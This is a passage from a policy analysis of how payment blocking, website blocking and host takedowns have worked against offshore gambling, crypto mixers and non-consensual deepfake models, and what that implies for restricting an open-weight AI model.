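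4. Will the country of origin cooperate? MacCarthy and Amodei both need China's help in the end, and both think it possible on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. Brookings expects a ban to provoke retaliation instead. China's government could stop a Chinese company from publishing its next model far more easily than any American agency could, so its willingness to do so may matter more than anything Washington does to hosts and cloud companies.

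## Cutting off payments

An offshore gambling site can change its web address in an afternoon, but its players still keep their money in banks that their own governments regulate. Payment-blocking laws require banks, card companies and other payment firms to refuse transfers to or from particular businesses. The United States passed such a law in 2006, and Norway's has been in force since 2010. In both countries, some of the largest operators left. It is much less clear how much offshore gambling fell, or how much of any drop was caused by payment blocking.

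### How a bank recognises a gambling payment

When a player enters her card number on a foreign poker site, the site's bank (the acquiring bank) sends a request through Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued her card. The request includes the amount, the merchant's name and a four-digit merchant category code for the type of business, such as 5411 for grocery shops or 7995 for betting. Her bank can automatically refuse every online payment with the code 7995 without having to know anything about the website.

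This works only if the code is accurate. The acquiring bank assigns the code when it opens the merchant's account, often relying on information from a payment processor, a firm that handles payments for many merchants. If the processor describes a poker site as a golf shop, the request arrives with a shop's code and her bank approves it. Paper cheques and ordinary bank transfers have no such code.

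An electronic wallet lets a player get round the check without anyone lying. The player pays the wallet company, which pays the casino, so her bank sees only the first payment. *Risky Business* (Laffey, 2008), a study of gambling firms listed in London, describes how the US Justice Department pressed card issuers to refuse gambling payments from 2003. Citibank and American Express did, and electronic wallets became the main way to pay. By 2006 the wallet company Neteller earned 85% of its revenue in the United States.

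### The US law of 2006

In September 2006, Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist attached the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA) to a port security bill, and it passed without debate in the Senate. Rose (2008), in *Implementation of the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act*, explains that the act does only two things. The act makes it a crime for a gambling business to accept money for unlawful online gambling, and it required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules for payment firms. Players do not violate the act by placing bets, and banks cannot commit the new crime.

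The Act relies on other federal and state laws to define unlawful gambling, and these differ. Rose, a law professor who lived in California, could legally bet online with a Californian bookmaker on a horse race, but the same bet from a laptop in Utah would have been illegal. His card company had no way of knowing where he was. The regulators declined to publish a list of illegal sites because they would have had to interpret every state's gambling law to compile one. Commenters pointed out in many of the 217 public responses to the draft rules that the regulators were asking bank employees to make a judgement the regulators considered beyond their own capacity.

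The draft also exempted most of the firms that handle a payment. For cheques, wire transfers and automated debits, only the gambling business's own bank had to make checks, and offshore casinos rarely bank in the United States under their own names. The final rules, which payment firms had to follow from June 2010, kept this approach and, for cards, relied mainly on category codes. Many banks found it simplest to refuse every payment coded 7995. When New Jersey licensed online casinos in 2013, banks declined some of their customers' cards too. The card networks later created separate codes for licensed sites.

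#### Who left and who stayed

The Act had its largest effect before any of these rules existed. Laffey lists fourteen companies on the London Stock Exchange that ran gambling sites for Americans or supplied them, together worth £9.5 billion in June 2006. Within days of the vote, the listed operators announced that they were leaving the US market. PartyGaming, the largest, lost 58% of its value in one day. A year later the group was worth about £3 billion.

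Listed companies could hardly keep breaking a law that Congress had just passed, and their executives had reason to be careful because US authorities had arrested managers of two such companies at American airports that summer. Private companies had less to lose, and three days after the Act became law, Absolute Poker announced that it would stay in the US market because Congress had "no control over" its payment transactions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011).

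American visits to gambling sites fell by 27% in the first month, according to figures Laffey takes from the web-monitoring firm comScore. Many players then moved to the private companies. By June 2007 PokerStars, UltimateBet and Full Tilt Poker all had far more American visitors than before. Laffey concludes that prohibition does not work, but his evidence supports only the narrower claim that driving out the most law-abiding sellers has little lasting effect if others are ready to replace them. He also wrote three years before prosecutors went after the replacements.

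Neteller's withdrawal, for example, is hard to credit to the Act itself. In January 2007 the FBI arrested two of the company's founders, and within days Neteller stopped handling gambling payments for Americans. It later forfeited $136 million. Rose points out that prosecutors did not charge the founders under the UIGEA, possibly because they had stopped running the company before the Act passed. In his view, the Justice Department's threats forced Neteller out and made the card companies block gambling payments. New payment firms soon appeared, and in October 2007 UltimateBet's website still recommended Visa and Mastercard to its American customers.

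#### The poker indictments of 2011

On 15 April 2011 federal prosecutors in New York charged eleven people connected with PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker. According to the Justice Department, the companies had kept taking deposits for more than four years.

At first, the poker companies' payment processors disguised payments from American players as purchases from hundreds of non-existent online merchants, some with working websites, that supposedly sold goods such as jewellery and golf balls. PokerStars acknowledged in an internal document from May 2009 that it received money through company names that "strongly imply the transaction has nothing to do with PokerStars". Banks kept finding and closing these accounts, so by late 2009 the companies turned to banks that would process the payments knowingly. Prosecutors said that SunFirst, a small bank in Utah, agreed to do so in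 return for a $10 million investment, which would give a processor and his associate a stake of more than 30%. The bank's vice chairman also received a $20,000 "bonus". One associate boasted by email that they were looking to buy "3 or 4 banks".

Blocking by category code had therefore made payments slower, more expensive and less reliable, but the companies could afford this because they kept about a third or more of the money they processed as their cut of each hand.

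Disguising the payments also exposed the companies to much more serious charges. Accepting money in breach of the UIGEA carries at most five years in prison, while conspiring to deceive a bank carries up to thirty. A fake golf shop was also much easier to explain to a jury than the law on online poker, since lawyers disagreed about whether the game was illegal. The payment rules did not stop the companies from taking American money, but gave them a reason to lie about it, which helped prosecutors.

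The authorities froze about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, seized five web addresses and sought at least $3 billion. PokerStars and Full Tilt stopped offering real-money games to Americans. Prosecutors later said that Full Tilt owed players around the world about $390 million but had only about $60 million in the bank. Under the settlement announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $731 Million Settlement* (2012), PokerStars agreed to forfeit $547 million and Full Tilt virtually all its assets. The Los Angeles Times' *PokerStars settles for $731 million, buys Full Tilt, pays players* (2012) reports that PokerStars admitted no wrongdoing and could apply to return if online poker became legal. It returned in New Jersey in 2016. Full Tilt's American victims had received about $118 million by the time the U.S. Department of Justice's *Acting Manhattan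 U.S. Attorney Announces Compensation Program* extended compensation to players at Absolute Poker.

The Justice Department could remove the market leaders because they had founders it could charge and large balances in banks that would obey a court order. Smaller offshore sites, such as Bovada, took on many of the Americans who wanted to keep playing.

#### How much Americans still gamble offshore

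Recent estimates of the size of the illegal US gambling market differ by a factor of about three. The American Gaming Association, which represents licensed casinos, estimated in 2025 that illegal online casinos kept nearly $19 billion a year from Americans after paying out winnings, and that illegal sports bookmakers, some of them not online, kept another $5 billion. Yield Sec, which sells monitoring of gambling websites, put illegal online gambling in the United States at $67 billion for 2024, or 74% of the online market. It produced that figure for the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, a pressure group. Licensed casinos want the government to act against their competitors, and a monitoring company benefits if the problem looks large, so both sources have an interest in high estimates.

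Even the lower figure is well above the level before the UIGEA. Laffey cites PartyGaming's figure of $13 billion for online gambling worldwide in 2005, half of it American. The American half, $6.5 billion, would be a little over $10 billion in 2024 prices. Many more people now gamble on their phones, and the market might have grown further without the Act. But eighteen years of payment blocking and several large prosecutions did not keep the offshore market small.

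### Norway's payment ban

Norway is a more likely example of success. It has about 4.5 million adults and a gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet, that publishes an estimate of the unlicensed market every year. Two providers have exclusive rights to the main games. Norsk Tipping offers sports betting and online casino games, and Norsk Rikstoto offers betting on horses. Since 2010, Norway has barred banks from processing stakes or winnings for operators without a Norwegian licence.

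For years the ban had the same weakness as the American one. Norwegian banks automatically blocked card payments with code 7995, so payment companies used other codes. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (2020), which checks that Norway follows European market rules, describes this and the later enforcement in a decision closing an industry complaint. In June 2015 Lotteritilsynet sent the banks a list of eleven companies that it believed existed wholly or mainly to carry gambling money. It did not know enough about the companies' accounts to order the banks to block them, so it could only encourage the banks to act. In March 2017 it ordered the banks to block seven accounts. Three of the payment companies affected then stopped serving unlicensed gambling sites, and the order against them lapsed.

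The government extended the duties of banks and other payment firms in January 2020. Some banks now contact customers who send money to foreign gambling companies, and some stop payments without waiting for an order.

#### What the market estimates show

Three annual reports from the regulator, Lotteritilsynet, cover the period since 2022: *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos NT og NR* (2024) and two editions of *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2025 and 2026). The first column of figures below is foreign operators' share of revenue from sports betting, casino games and horse racing, the markets where they compete with the Norwegian providers.

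| Year | Foreign share of contested games | Estimated foreign revenue (kroner) | Casino players whose last game was on a foreign site | People who used a foreign site in the past year (Norsk Tipping's survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36% | | 44% | |
| 2023 | 32% (29–35%) | 1.4–1.9 billion | 18% | 5.8% |
| 2024 | 25% (22–28%) | 1.1–1.5 billion | 10% | 6.0% |
| 2025 | 31% (28–34%) | 1.7–2.1 billion | 10% | 6.2% |

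Lotteritilsynet changed how it estimates the foreign share for both 2024 and 2025, so the apparent sharp fall in 2024 and recovery a year later may not reflect real changes. For 2024 it dropped a consultancy's estimate that did not account for the bans on payments and television advertising. For 2025 it started using web traffic, because the foreign companies whose published sales it had relied on had left Norway. The new figure also includes teenagers who gamble with "skins", decorative items from video games. Lotteritilsynet says it cannot conclude that the foreign market grew.

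Part of the improvement in 2024 comes from a known figure, Norsk Tipping's own revenue from contested online games, which rose from 2.6 billion kroner to 3.1 billion. If foreign revenue had stayed at the regulator's 2023 estimate of 1.6 billion, the foreign share would still have fallen from 32% to about 29%. The other four percentage points of the decline depend on the estimate that foreign revenue dropped to 1.3 billion. Some of Norsk Tipping's growth may have come from people who had never used a foreign site.

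The surveys also give different results. In the regulator's survey, far fewer casino players now say they last played on a foreign site, but most of that drop came in 2023, when the regulator switched from telephone interviews to an online panel. Norsk Tipping's survey shows no fall in the number of people who use foreign sites. Both could be true if people still use foreign sites but play there less often. Money has probably moved towards the Norwegian providers since 2022, but nobody has measured the amount well.

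#### Why nobody can isolate the payment ban

Lotteritilsynet thinks the payment ban has "probably" done more than any other measure. It bases this on conversations with players, media coverage, gambling forums, and statements from banks and gambling companies. This evidence helps explain why particular companies left, but it does not measure the ban's effect on gambling.

Over the same few years, foreign companies also cut their television advertising aimed at Norway, with spending down 95% in the year from August 2022. The share of players on foreign sites who had found their latest site through a television advertisement fell from 27% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. The regulator imposed running fines on a subsidiary of Kindred, then the largest foreign operator. Since January 2025 it has also been able to order internet providers to block sites, and by March 2026 it had blocked 238. Some operators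 changed their sites or shut out Norwegian players as soon as its inspections began in autumn 2024. A company that leaves Norway gives up its payments, advertising and web address together, so its departure is weak evidence of which loss mattered most.

The most direct evidence comes from a question in the regulator's 2023 surveys. Of 182 people who played on foreign sites, 99 knew about the payment ban. Twenty-five of them said it had affected how they gambled, including 14 who now played only with Norwegian providers. Among 1,832 people who already played only with Norwegian providers, another 41 said they had switched because of the ban. In total, 55 people said they had given up foreign sites because of the ban, compared with 182 who had used one in the past year. The numbers are small and people are poor judges of their own motives, but an effect of this size would be worthwhile.

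Nearly half of those who still used foreign sites had never heard of the ban. Their payments were presumably going through.

### India's ban and cryptocurrency casinos

An Indian law that received presidential assent on 22 August 2025 banned all online games played for money, including fantasy cricket and other games of skill that Indian courts had long allowed. It also banned advertising these games and prohibited banks from processing payments for them. The law was to take effect on a date the government would set later, but Dream11, the largest fantasy-sports company, and its main rivals stopped their paid games within days.

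Payments to gaming companies through UPI, the instant payment system that most Indians use, fell by about a quarter between July and August, according to the body that runs UPI. The large companies closed their paid games for roughly the last nine days of August, or 29% of the month, so the fall is close to what you would expect if these payments had nearly stopped during those days.

That large change is a poor test of payment blocking. The duty on banks was not yet in force in August, and payments fell because the companies had closed their games in anticipation of the ban. The data also can't show how many players moved to offshore sites. These sites often collect Indian deposits through personal bank accounts that they rent from ordinary people, so a deposit looks like a transfer to a friend. A proper before-and-after comparison would need reliable figures for offshore gambling, and none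 exist.

Players can also pay casinos in cryptocurrency. A player buys coins on an exchange, sends them to the casino's address and takes her winnings out the same way. Her bank sees only the payment to the exchange. It could refuse all payments to exchanges, but this would also stop customers who only want to invest. The exchange can act more precisely, because it sees which address the coins go to and could refuse known casino addresses. A determined player can get around that check by sending the coins to her own wallet first.

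Estimates of this market are as uncertain as those for offshore gambling in general. Yield Sec calculated for the Financial Times that cryptocurrency casinos kept more than $80 billion of their players' money in 2024, about five times as much as in 2022. Stake, usually described as the largest, took in around $4.7 billion that year. If both figures are right, Stake has less than 6% of the market. That seems low for the leading company in a business that depends so heavily on brand and advertising, so the total may well be too high. The growth is easier to believe, since cryptocurrency casinos now sponsor football clubs and pay well-known streamers to gamble on camera.

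Buying cryptocurrency takes an account, an identity check and some patience, so it probably still discourages people who gamble on impulse. It discourages heavy gamblers much less, because they only need to learn the procedure once.

### Measured evidence from spam

As of 2023, nobody had published an evaluation of blocking gambling payments, and research on website blocking was thin too. No evaluation of payment blocking seems to have appeared since. The closest measurements come from computer scientists who studied the sale of counterfeit drugs, watches and software through spam email.

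In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues studied which part of the spam business would be hardest for sellers to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months, followed the links and identified the sellers behind the sites. Then they placed more than a hundred orders and recorded which bank took the money. The sellers used a huge number of web addresses and many hosting companies, but three banks handled the payments for 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. A seller can register a new web address in minutes for a few dollars, while a new merchant account takes days or weeks and needs a bank's approval.

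*Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) examined what happened when companies acted on this idea. A brand owner bought a counterfeit from a spam site, identified the acquiring bank from the transaction and complained to the card network. The network could then fine the bank, which usually closed the seller's account. Over two years of test purchases, the researchers saw sellers repeatedly lose accounts, and some stopped taking cards or closed down. One seller complained on an underground forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". The survivors used new company names and other banks. They also started vetting customers to keep out test buyers, which lost them genuine sales.

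The method worked best when someone kept making test purchases and filing complaints. It required no new law, because selling counterfeits already broke the card networks' rules. Each complaint cost little more than the item purchased, such as a fake handbag or some pills.

Offshore gambling is probably harder to disrupt by blocking payments. Someone who clicks on a spam link is making a small one-off purchase, and if his card fails he is likely to give up. A regular gambler has a reason to set up an e-wallet. A casino with a foreign licence can also find acquiring banks that can serve it without breaking local law, whereas few banks would openly defend serving sellers of counterfeit pills. The spam results are therefore better read as evidence of what payment blocking can do in favourable conditions.

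### Where money changes hands in AI

Kimi K3's weights are free to download from Hugging Face, and users can pass copies to each other without paying, so banks have no transaction to refuse. Payment blocking therefore has no effect on someone who already has a suitable computer.

Most people who use a model as large as K3 do pay somebody, for hosted access or for rented chips. Payment blocking could reach both kinds of business, but a bank cannot tell whether a customer is renting chips to run a banned model or to forecast the weather, because both payments have the same code for computer services. Refusing all payments with that code would cut off much of the software industry. Banks would need a list of specific companies, as in Norway, and someone would have to work out which companies belonged on it.

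A company that sold access only to banned models would be easy to put on a payment blocklist. A marketplace such as OpenRouter would be much harder, because it sells access to hundreds of models through one account. The government could threaten to block payments to the whole marketplace unless it removed the banned models. An American marketplace would surely comply, but the government could also order it directly to remove them. Payment blocking is therefore useful mainly against foreign sellers with American customers.

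Foreign sellers could disguise themselves much as the poker companies did, and more easily, because they really are in the computer business. Some marketplaces, such as OpenRouter, already accept cryptocurrency. Customers who wanted a banned model because it was cheap would probably choose another one rather than go to the trouble of paying that way. But criminals who extort money from companies already handle cryptocurrency, and renting a machine that can run K3 is not a large expense for them.

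Payment blocking could also reduce what developers earn. If American banks refused payments to Moonshot AI for access to K3 or for the right to resell it, Moonshot would have less money to train its next model. This may matter more than the effect on current users, because users of open weights depend on developers to release new models. The effect would be slow, though, and weak if Chinese customers and investors made up the difference.

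#### Civitai

Civitai, an American website where people share image-generating models for free, has already faced payment pressure. Most of its models are small modifications of a larger open model. Users had uploaded thousands that imitated particular people, and others used these to make sexual images of women without their consent. In 2025, a group at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models of real people, most of them on Civitai. Together, these models had almost 15 million downloads.

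The downloads were free, but Civitai earned money from memberships and from a virtual currency that people spent on generating images on its servers. In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned some categories of extreme content and tightened its rules on sexual images. Its card processor still wasn't satisfied, and card payments stopped in May. That month Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people, citing its payment partners and new laws. It kept other sexual material and asked users to pay in other ways, including cryptocurrency. It later accepted cards again on a separate version of the site without explicit content.

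Civitai's payment processor, a private company, withdrew its service, and within weeks the largest collection of such models had closed to the public, all without a court order. The new laws may also have influenced Civitai, but it had hosted these models for more than two years despite public criticism, so the loss of its processor probably explains much of the timing.

Users had already begun to save copies. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face. The uploaders had left the celebrities' names out of the file titles and organised the work on the chat service Discord. A separate website let anyone enter a model's old Civitai address and find the new copy.

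Five thousand is about a seventh of the Oxford count, although the two figures cover somewhat different collections and people may have saved the most popular models first. Many of the rest probably survive on private drives. Someone who wanted a model of a well-known actress could still get one if he knew where to look, but visitors to Civitai would no longer come across it by accident. The site hosting the new copies stored them for free and earned its money in other ways, so the processor that had pressured Civitai had no leverage over them.

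## Blocking websites, file hosts and cloud services

Hugging Face, which stored the copies of Civitai's deleted models, could have removed them. Governments have long sought similar help from internet companies against offshore casinos, mostly by requiring internet providers to block listed websites. In a 2018 report for the European Commission, Hörnle and colleagues found that 60% of countries in the European Economic Area blocked gambling sites this way, twice the share that blocked payments.

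### How an internet provider blocks a casino

A website has a name, such as example.com, and its server has a numerical internet address. When a player types the name, her device looks up the address in a directory called the domain name system (DNS) and then connects to the server. Her internet provider usually runs the directory and always carries the connection, so it can interfere with either step.

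The easiest method is to block the casino's domain name in the internet provider's directory of names (DNS). This takes little more than a line in a file, and most countries that block sites do it this way. It blocks everything under that name, including any lawful pages, though a casino's site has few of those. Players can get around the block by setting their devices to use another company's directory, and the casino can register a new name.

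The provider can also refuse to carry traffic to the server's internet address. This costs little too, and the player can't get around it by switching directories, but it also blocks any unrelated websites on the same server. In April 2013 Australia's financial regulator had providers block the address of a fraudulent investment site, which cut off about 1,200 other websites, including a free university's site in Melbourne.

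Blocking an exact page is the most precise method and the most expensive, because the internet provider needs special equipment to inspect its customers' traffic. This inspection also raises privacy objections. Page blocking works badly now that most websites encrypt their connections, because the provider can usually see which site a customer is visiting but not which page. The provider can still block a casino, since the whole site is unlawful, but it could not easily block one model on a site such as Hugging Face without blocking them all.

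A virtual private network (VPN), which relays a customer's traffic through a server elsewhere, gets round every one of these methods.

### What blocklists have done to gambling

Internet providers do not always block every site a regulator lists. In 2015 Ververis and colleagues tested Greek networks with software that detects interference, and found that some providers blocked every address on the gambling regulator's list while one blocked only 22%. The list, which officials updated by hand and published as a PDF, contained duplicates, expired and misspelled addresses, and three sites that had nothing to do with gambling. Some of the blocks also cut off companies' email.

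In Cyprus, the blocklist grew from 95 entries in February 2013 to 2,563 in April 2017, or about 49 new entries a month. The count alone doesn't show whether it grew because the regulator got better at finding casinos or because the same casinos kept coming back under new names.

Australia has run a larger scheme since November 2019, when the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) first asked internet providers to block illegal gambling sites. By 2025, providers had blocked more than 1,000 sites at its request, and ACMA counted more than 220 services that had left the country and stopped taking Australian bets. Blocking can't explain all of these departures, because ACMA counts them from 2017, when Parliament tightened the law, and dozens of services left before the first block. Fines and pressure through the operators' home regulators probably explain many of the departures.

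No independent body seems to publish a regular estimate of what Australians spend on offshore gambling. A government review in 2015 heard that offshore betting might amount to as much as A$400 million a year. More recent estimates commissioned by licensed bookmakers run into the billions, but they also cover casino games, and the bookmakers want the government to act against their offshore competitors. Comparing these figures is therefore almost no help in judging whether blocking reduced offshore gambling.

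Britain's Gambling Commission has relied more on search engines. In 2024–25 it reported more than 100,000 web addresses to them, and they removed more than half from their results. This makes illegal casinos harder to find by accident, but doesn't stop a player who already has the address. The consultancy Frontier Economics, working for the licensed industry's trade body, estimated in 2024 that people in Britain staked £2.7 billion a year on illegal sites. That estimate covers only one point in time, and it counts money staked, much of which players win back and bet again.

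Regulators could easily collect better evidence. Estonia, France, Spain and Poland redirect blocked visitors to an official page explaining that the casino is illegal, and a regulator can count the visits to such a page. If it also followed a sample of players over time, it could learn whether they gave up, moved to a licensed site or found another offshore one. For now, the evidence shows at most that site blocking inconveniences casual players and gives operators extra work.

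### Seizing a mixer's servers

Police can do more when they can physically reach the server. On 15 March 2023 German and American authorities shut down ChipMixer, a custodial mixer that had handled about 152,000 bitcoin since 2017, by Europol's estimate. They seized its servers in Germany, along with seven terabytes of data and some 1,900 bitcoin, then worth about €44 million. Customers couldn't use a VPN to get around the shutdown, as they can when a casino's website is blocked, because the service itself was offline. Anyone who had left coins there lost access to them.

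Other mixers took over some of the business. Sinbad, which had opened a few months earlier, was popular with North Korean hackers until authorities seized its website that November. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, then saw the hackers move to YoMix, whose deposits grew more than fivefold during 2023. Cryptomixer operated from 2016 until Swiss and German police seized its servers in late 2025.

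Chainalysis estimated that mixers nevertheless received less money from addresses linked to crime in 2023, $504 million, about half as much as in 2022. ChipMixer's closure probably contributed to the fall, but so did the sanctions on Tornado Cash. Criminals were also turning to bridges, services that move value from one blockchain to another, and the illicit money sent to bridges more than doubled that year.

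Seizing a file host's servers would not stop a model in the same way, because people who had downloaded it would still have their copies.

### Where people get weights

Hugging Face is by far the largest host. It held more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for the research group AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). The other places to get or run open models differ in who controls them and in their grounds for removing anything.

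| Place | Who controls it | What gets a model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An American company | Breaking its content policy, usually after a user reports it |
| ModelScope | Alibaba, in China | Breaking its content policy or Chinese law |
| GitHub | Microsoft, in the United States | Copyright notices, breaches of its terms, sanctions |
| Peer-to-peer networks | Nobody | Every person sharing the file has to stop |
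| Cloud companies | Mostly American or Chinese firms | They can close a customer's account but rarely see what it runs |
| Firms that run open models for customers | Companies in many countries | They can stop offering the model |

The rules that hosting sites set for models reflect local law and taste. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) compared the published policies of seven sites that host image-generating models. All seven restrict models that imitate real people. ModelScope also restricts all sexual content and political misinformation. Hugging Face has no rule on political misinformation, and its rules on sexual content mainly forbid material involving minors or people who have not consented.

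The companies have a lot of discretion in applying these rules. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face took down several models that made the Chinese president appear to sing. A co-founder removed one of them, citing impersonation without consent. The company left up models that did the same with Joe Biden. China was blocking Hugging Face at the time, and the company called the ban "regrettable".

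None of these policies would remove Kimi K3, because the hosts' rules mostly cover offensive or unlawful content, and a general-purpose model that is good at attacking networks doesn't break them. A government that wanted the model taken down would have to order the hosts to remove it. An American order would bind Hugging Face and GitHub but not ModelScope, where Chinese developers also commonly publish and which Americans can reach from an ordinary browser.

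GitHub mostly stores the software for running models rather than the weights, partly because it rejects ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used the models they were tracking, but only six held the model files. Removing the software would affect lawful users of every open model.

Peer-to-peer sharing needs no host. With BitTorrent, the usual system, a small index lists the pieces of a file, and everyone who downloads a piece can pass it on. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted a torrent of it on the forum 4chan. Meta sent removal requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, but there was no company it could ask to withdraw the torrent. A torrent needs someone to keep a complete copy online. This is easy with a popular model but may become a problem for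 an unpopular one the size of K3.

### Models of real people, removed and re-uploaded

The best evidence on what happens when hosts delete models comes from Civitai's models for generating images of real people. Most are adapters, small files added to a larger model so that it can depict a particular person.

The Oxford count of these models comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025). Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded such models, about half had posted just one, and a single user had posted 975. One of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Within two popular families of image models, *Deepfakes on Demand* found 1,884 models on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face that imitated real people.

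Hugging Face and Civitai both had rules that should have caught many of these models. Hawkins and colleagues read Hugging Face's policy as forbidding content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai forbade sexual images of real people but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by showing only innocent examples. Gorwa and Veale had already pointed out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) that Civitai made it easy to combine a model of a celebrity with a pornographic one. A moderator who checks each file separately may find nothing wrong with either.

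#### What survived Civitai's ban

Civitai banned these models in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* described the site as a critical resource for people making such images. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the models. Reporters found about 5,000 copies on Hugging Face, about a tenth of that number.

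The reporters found the copies with the help of Wagner and Cetinic (2025), who had collected data on Civitai's models for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. The two researchers had recorded each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that is the same for identical files. The reporters could search for these hashes on the rescuers' search page, which also accepted old Civitai addresses.

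Hugging Face could have used the same codes to find and delete the copies. It did not answer 404 Media's questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that a group of the company's executives had publicly called for an end to non-consensual deepfakes the year before. The copies survived at least partly because nobody at the company had looked for them, a problem that a legal duty could fix.

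Wang and colleagues looked at the wider market up to May 2026. On eight sites, they identified 23,947 models advertised for uses the sites' own rules restrict, and found that 41% were copies of models from elsewhere. An archive site that publishes no content rules listed 8,318 of the 23,947 models, including 997 that Civitai had since removed. Only 935 of the models imitate real people. Three-quarters produce sexual content, often of fictional characters, and over a third copy someone's intellectual property. The classification agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time.

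For an enforcer, the most useful finding is that few places hold the copies. The archive mostly links to files that other sites store. For about 2,100 of its listings, the files were on Hugging Face, in 942 collections belonging to only 424 accounts. The archive therefore relies heavily on one American company, which could delete those collections in an afternoon, even though the archive seems to be beyond anyone's control. The archivists would presumably look for another host, but few offer to store so much data for free.

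#### Whether removal reduced abuse

Some users moved to places that are harder to police. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments from a 4chan community between June and November 2025. They found guides that linked to torrents of 156 adapters depicting 141 famous women. Commenters said one prolific maker shared his work only by torrent because he was American. Talk of models and tools rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers think may reflect Civitai's ban. Their data start after the ban, so they can't compare activity before and after it.

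The same comments suggest that the ban had some effect. One user complained that since Civitai's ban "we had to make private new ones", and could not find models of two women he wanted. Only 62 of 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image received a recorded response. Automated labelling will have missed some replies, but people without the skills to make images clearly struggled to get them there.

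People who can no longer download a deleted adapter can turn to commercial "nudify" services, which require no skill. Medeiros and colleagues counted 54 of these services in discussions on Reddit. Someone willing to learn can also train a replacement adapter from about 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes on a good gaming computer, according to the tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues examined. Deleting an adapter therefore does little to stop a determined person.

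*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), a study of forums where people share these images, supports a pessimistic view of blocking. MrDeepfakes, the largest such site, closed in May 2025, about a week after Congress passed a law against publishing the images. The site blamed a service provider that had permanently cut it off. The study found that users moved to other platforms and that overall activity did not slow. In five of the seven cases it examined, the forums' deepfake sections grew faster than their other sections.

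Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, list eleven kinds of technology behind such images, from training data and search engines to app stores and payment firms. They argue that taking down one image, model or app at a time fails because another soon appears. That seems right for the supply as a whole, but Civitai's ban still matters to individual women because it made a stranger less likely to find a ready-made model of them with one search.

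### Recognising an altered copy

Hashes catch only exact copies. Changing one number in a file of several billion produces an unrelated hash, and ordinary modifications change far more. Compressing a model rewrites nearly every number in it, fine-tuning shifts many of them slightly, and merging blends the weights of two or more models into one. A blocklist of hashes would miss all of the resulting models, although most people who modify models are not trying to evade anyone.

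A host could instead rely on what uploaders say about their models. Hugging Face lets them name the model they started from and the licence that applies. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how well this information survives. They collected records of 2.1 million repositories in October 2025 and reconstructed about a million links between models and the ones they came from. They then took 1,916 original models whose licences forbid certain harmful uses and checked whether their 133,812 descendants still showed such restrictions.

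The share of models that still showed a restriction fell by half with every 1.31 steps from a restricted original. On that curve, about 59% of models made directly from the original still show a restriction, falling to 35% after two steps and 20% after three. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities automatically, but it carries the parent's licence only if the uploader copies it.

The researchers also asked how often the public record was good enough to judge a model's status. After one step, it was good enough for 38% of descendants. That share rose above half at some points over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Software packages lose their licence terms too, but in a comparison with Python's package library, the loss levelled off after a few steps. A Python package has to list the other packages it needs in a machine-readable form, so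 the chain can still be traced.

A licence can remain legally binding after its notice has disappeared, so the study measures what an outsider can find out, not what the law requires. A government enforcing a ban would probably do worse than these numbers suggest. Xu and colleagues could trace only the links that uploaders disclosed or that a model's name revealed, and someone who uploads a descendant of a banned model has a reason not to disclose the link or reveal it in the name. The Senate's draft defence bill would cover models "substantially derived" from those of ten Chinese companies, so enforcing it would depend on someone being able to identify those models.

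Stricter host rules might help. The researchers simulated two rules for models with missing licences. Under the first, models automatically inherited their parents' restrictions. This achieved nothing until the host enforced it on more than half of these models, because many had no ancestor with a known licence. The second rule required every such model to declare a licence, with restrictions assumed if nobody knew what the licence was. It worked much better, extending the traceable chain from seven steps to about twenty at 75% enforcement.

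#### Testing the weights themselves

Comparing the models' weights is more reliable. Models trained separately start from different random values and end up with unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. A statistical comparison can therefore show that two models are related even if the uploader doesn't disclose it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind, some of which can reconstruct a family tree of models from weights alone. A developer can also add a watermark before release, such as a faint pattern in the weights or an unusual response to a secret prompt.

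Developers have to choose to add watermarks, and watermarks that are hard to notice tend to be easier to remove. Comparing weights doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but it fails against distillation, which can pass on much of a model's ability without copying any of its weights.

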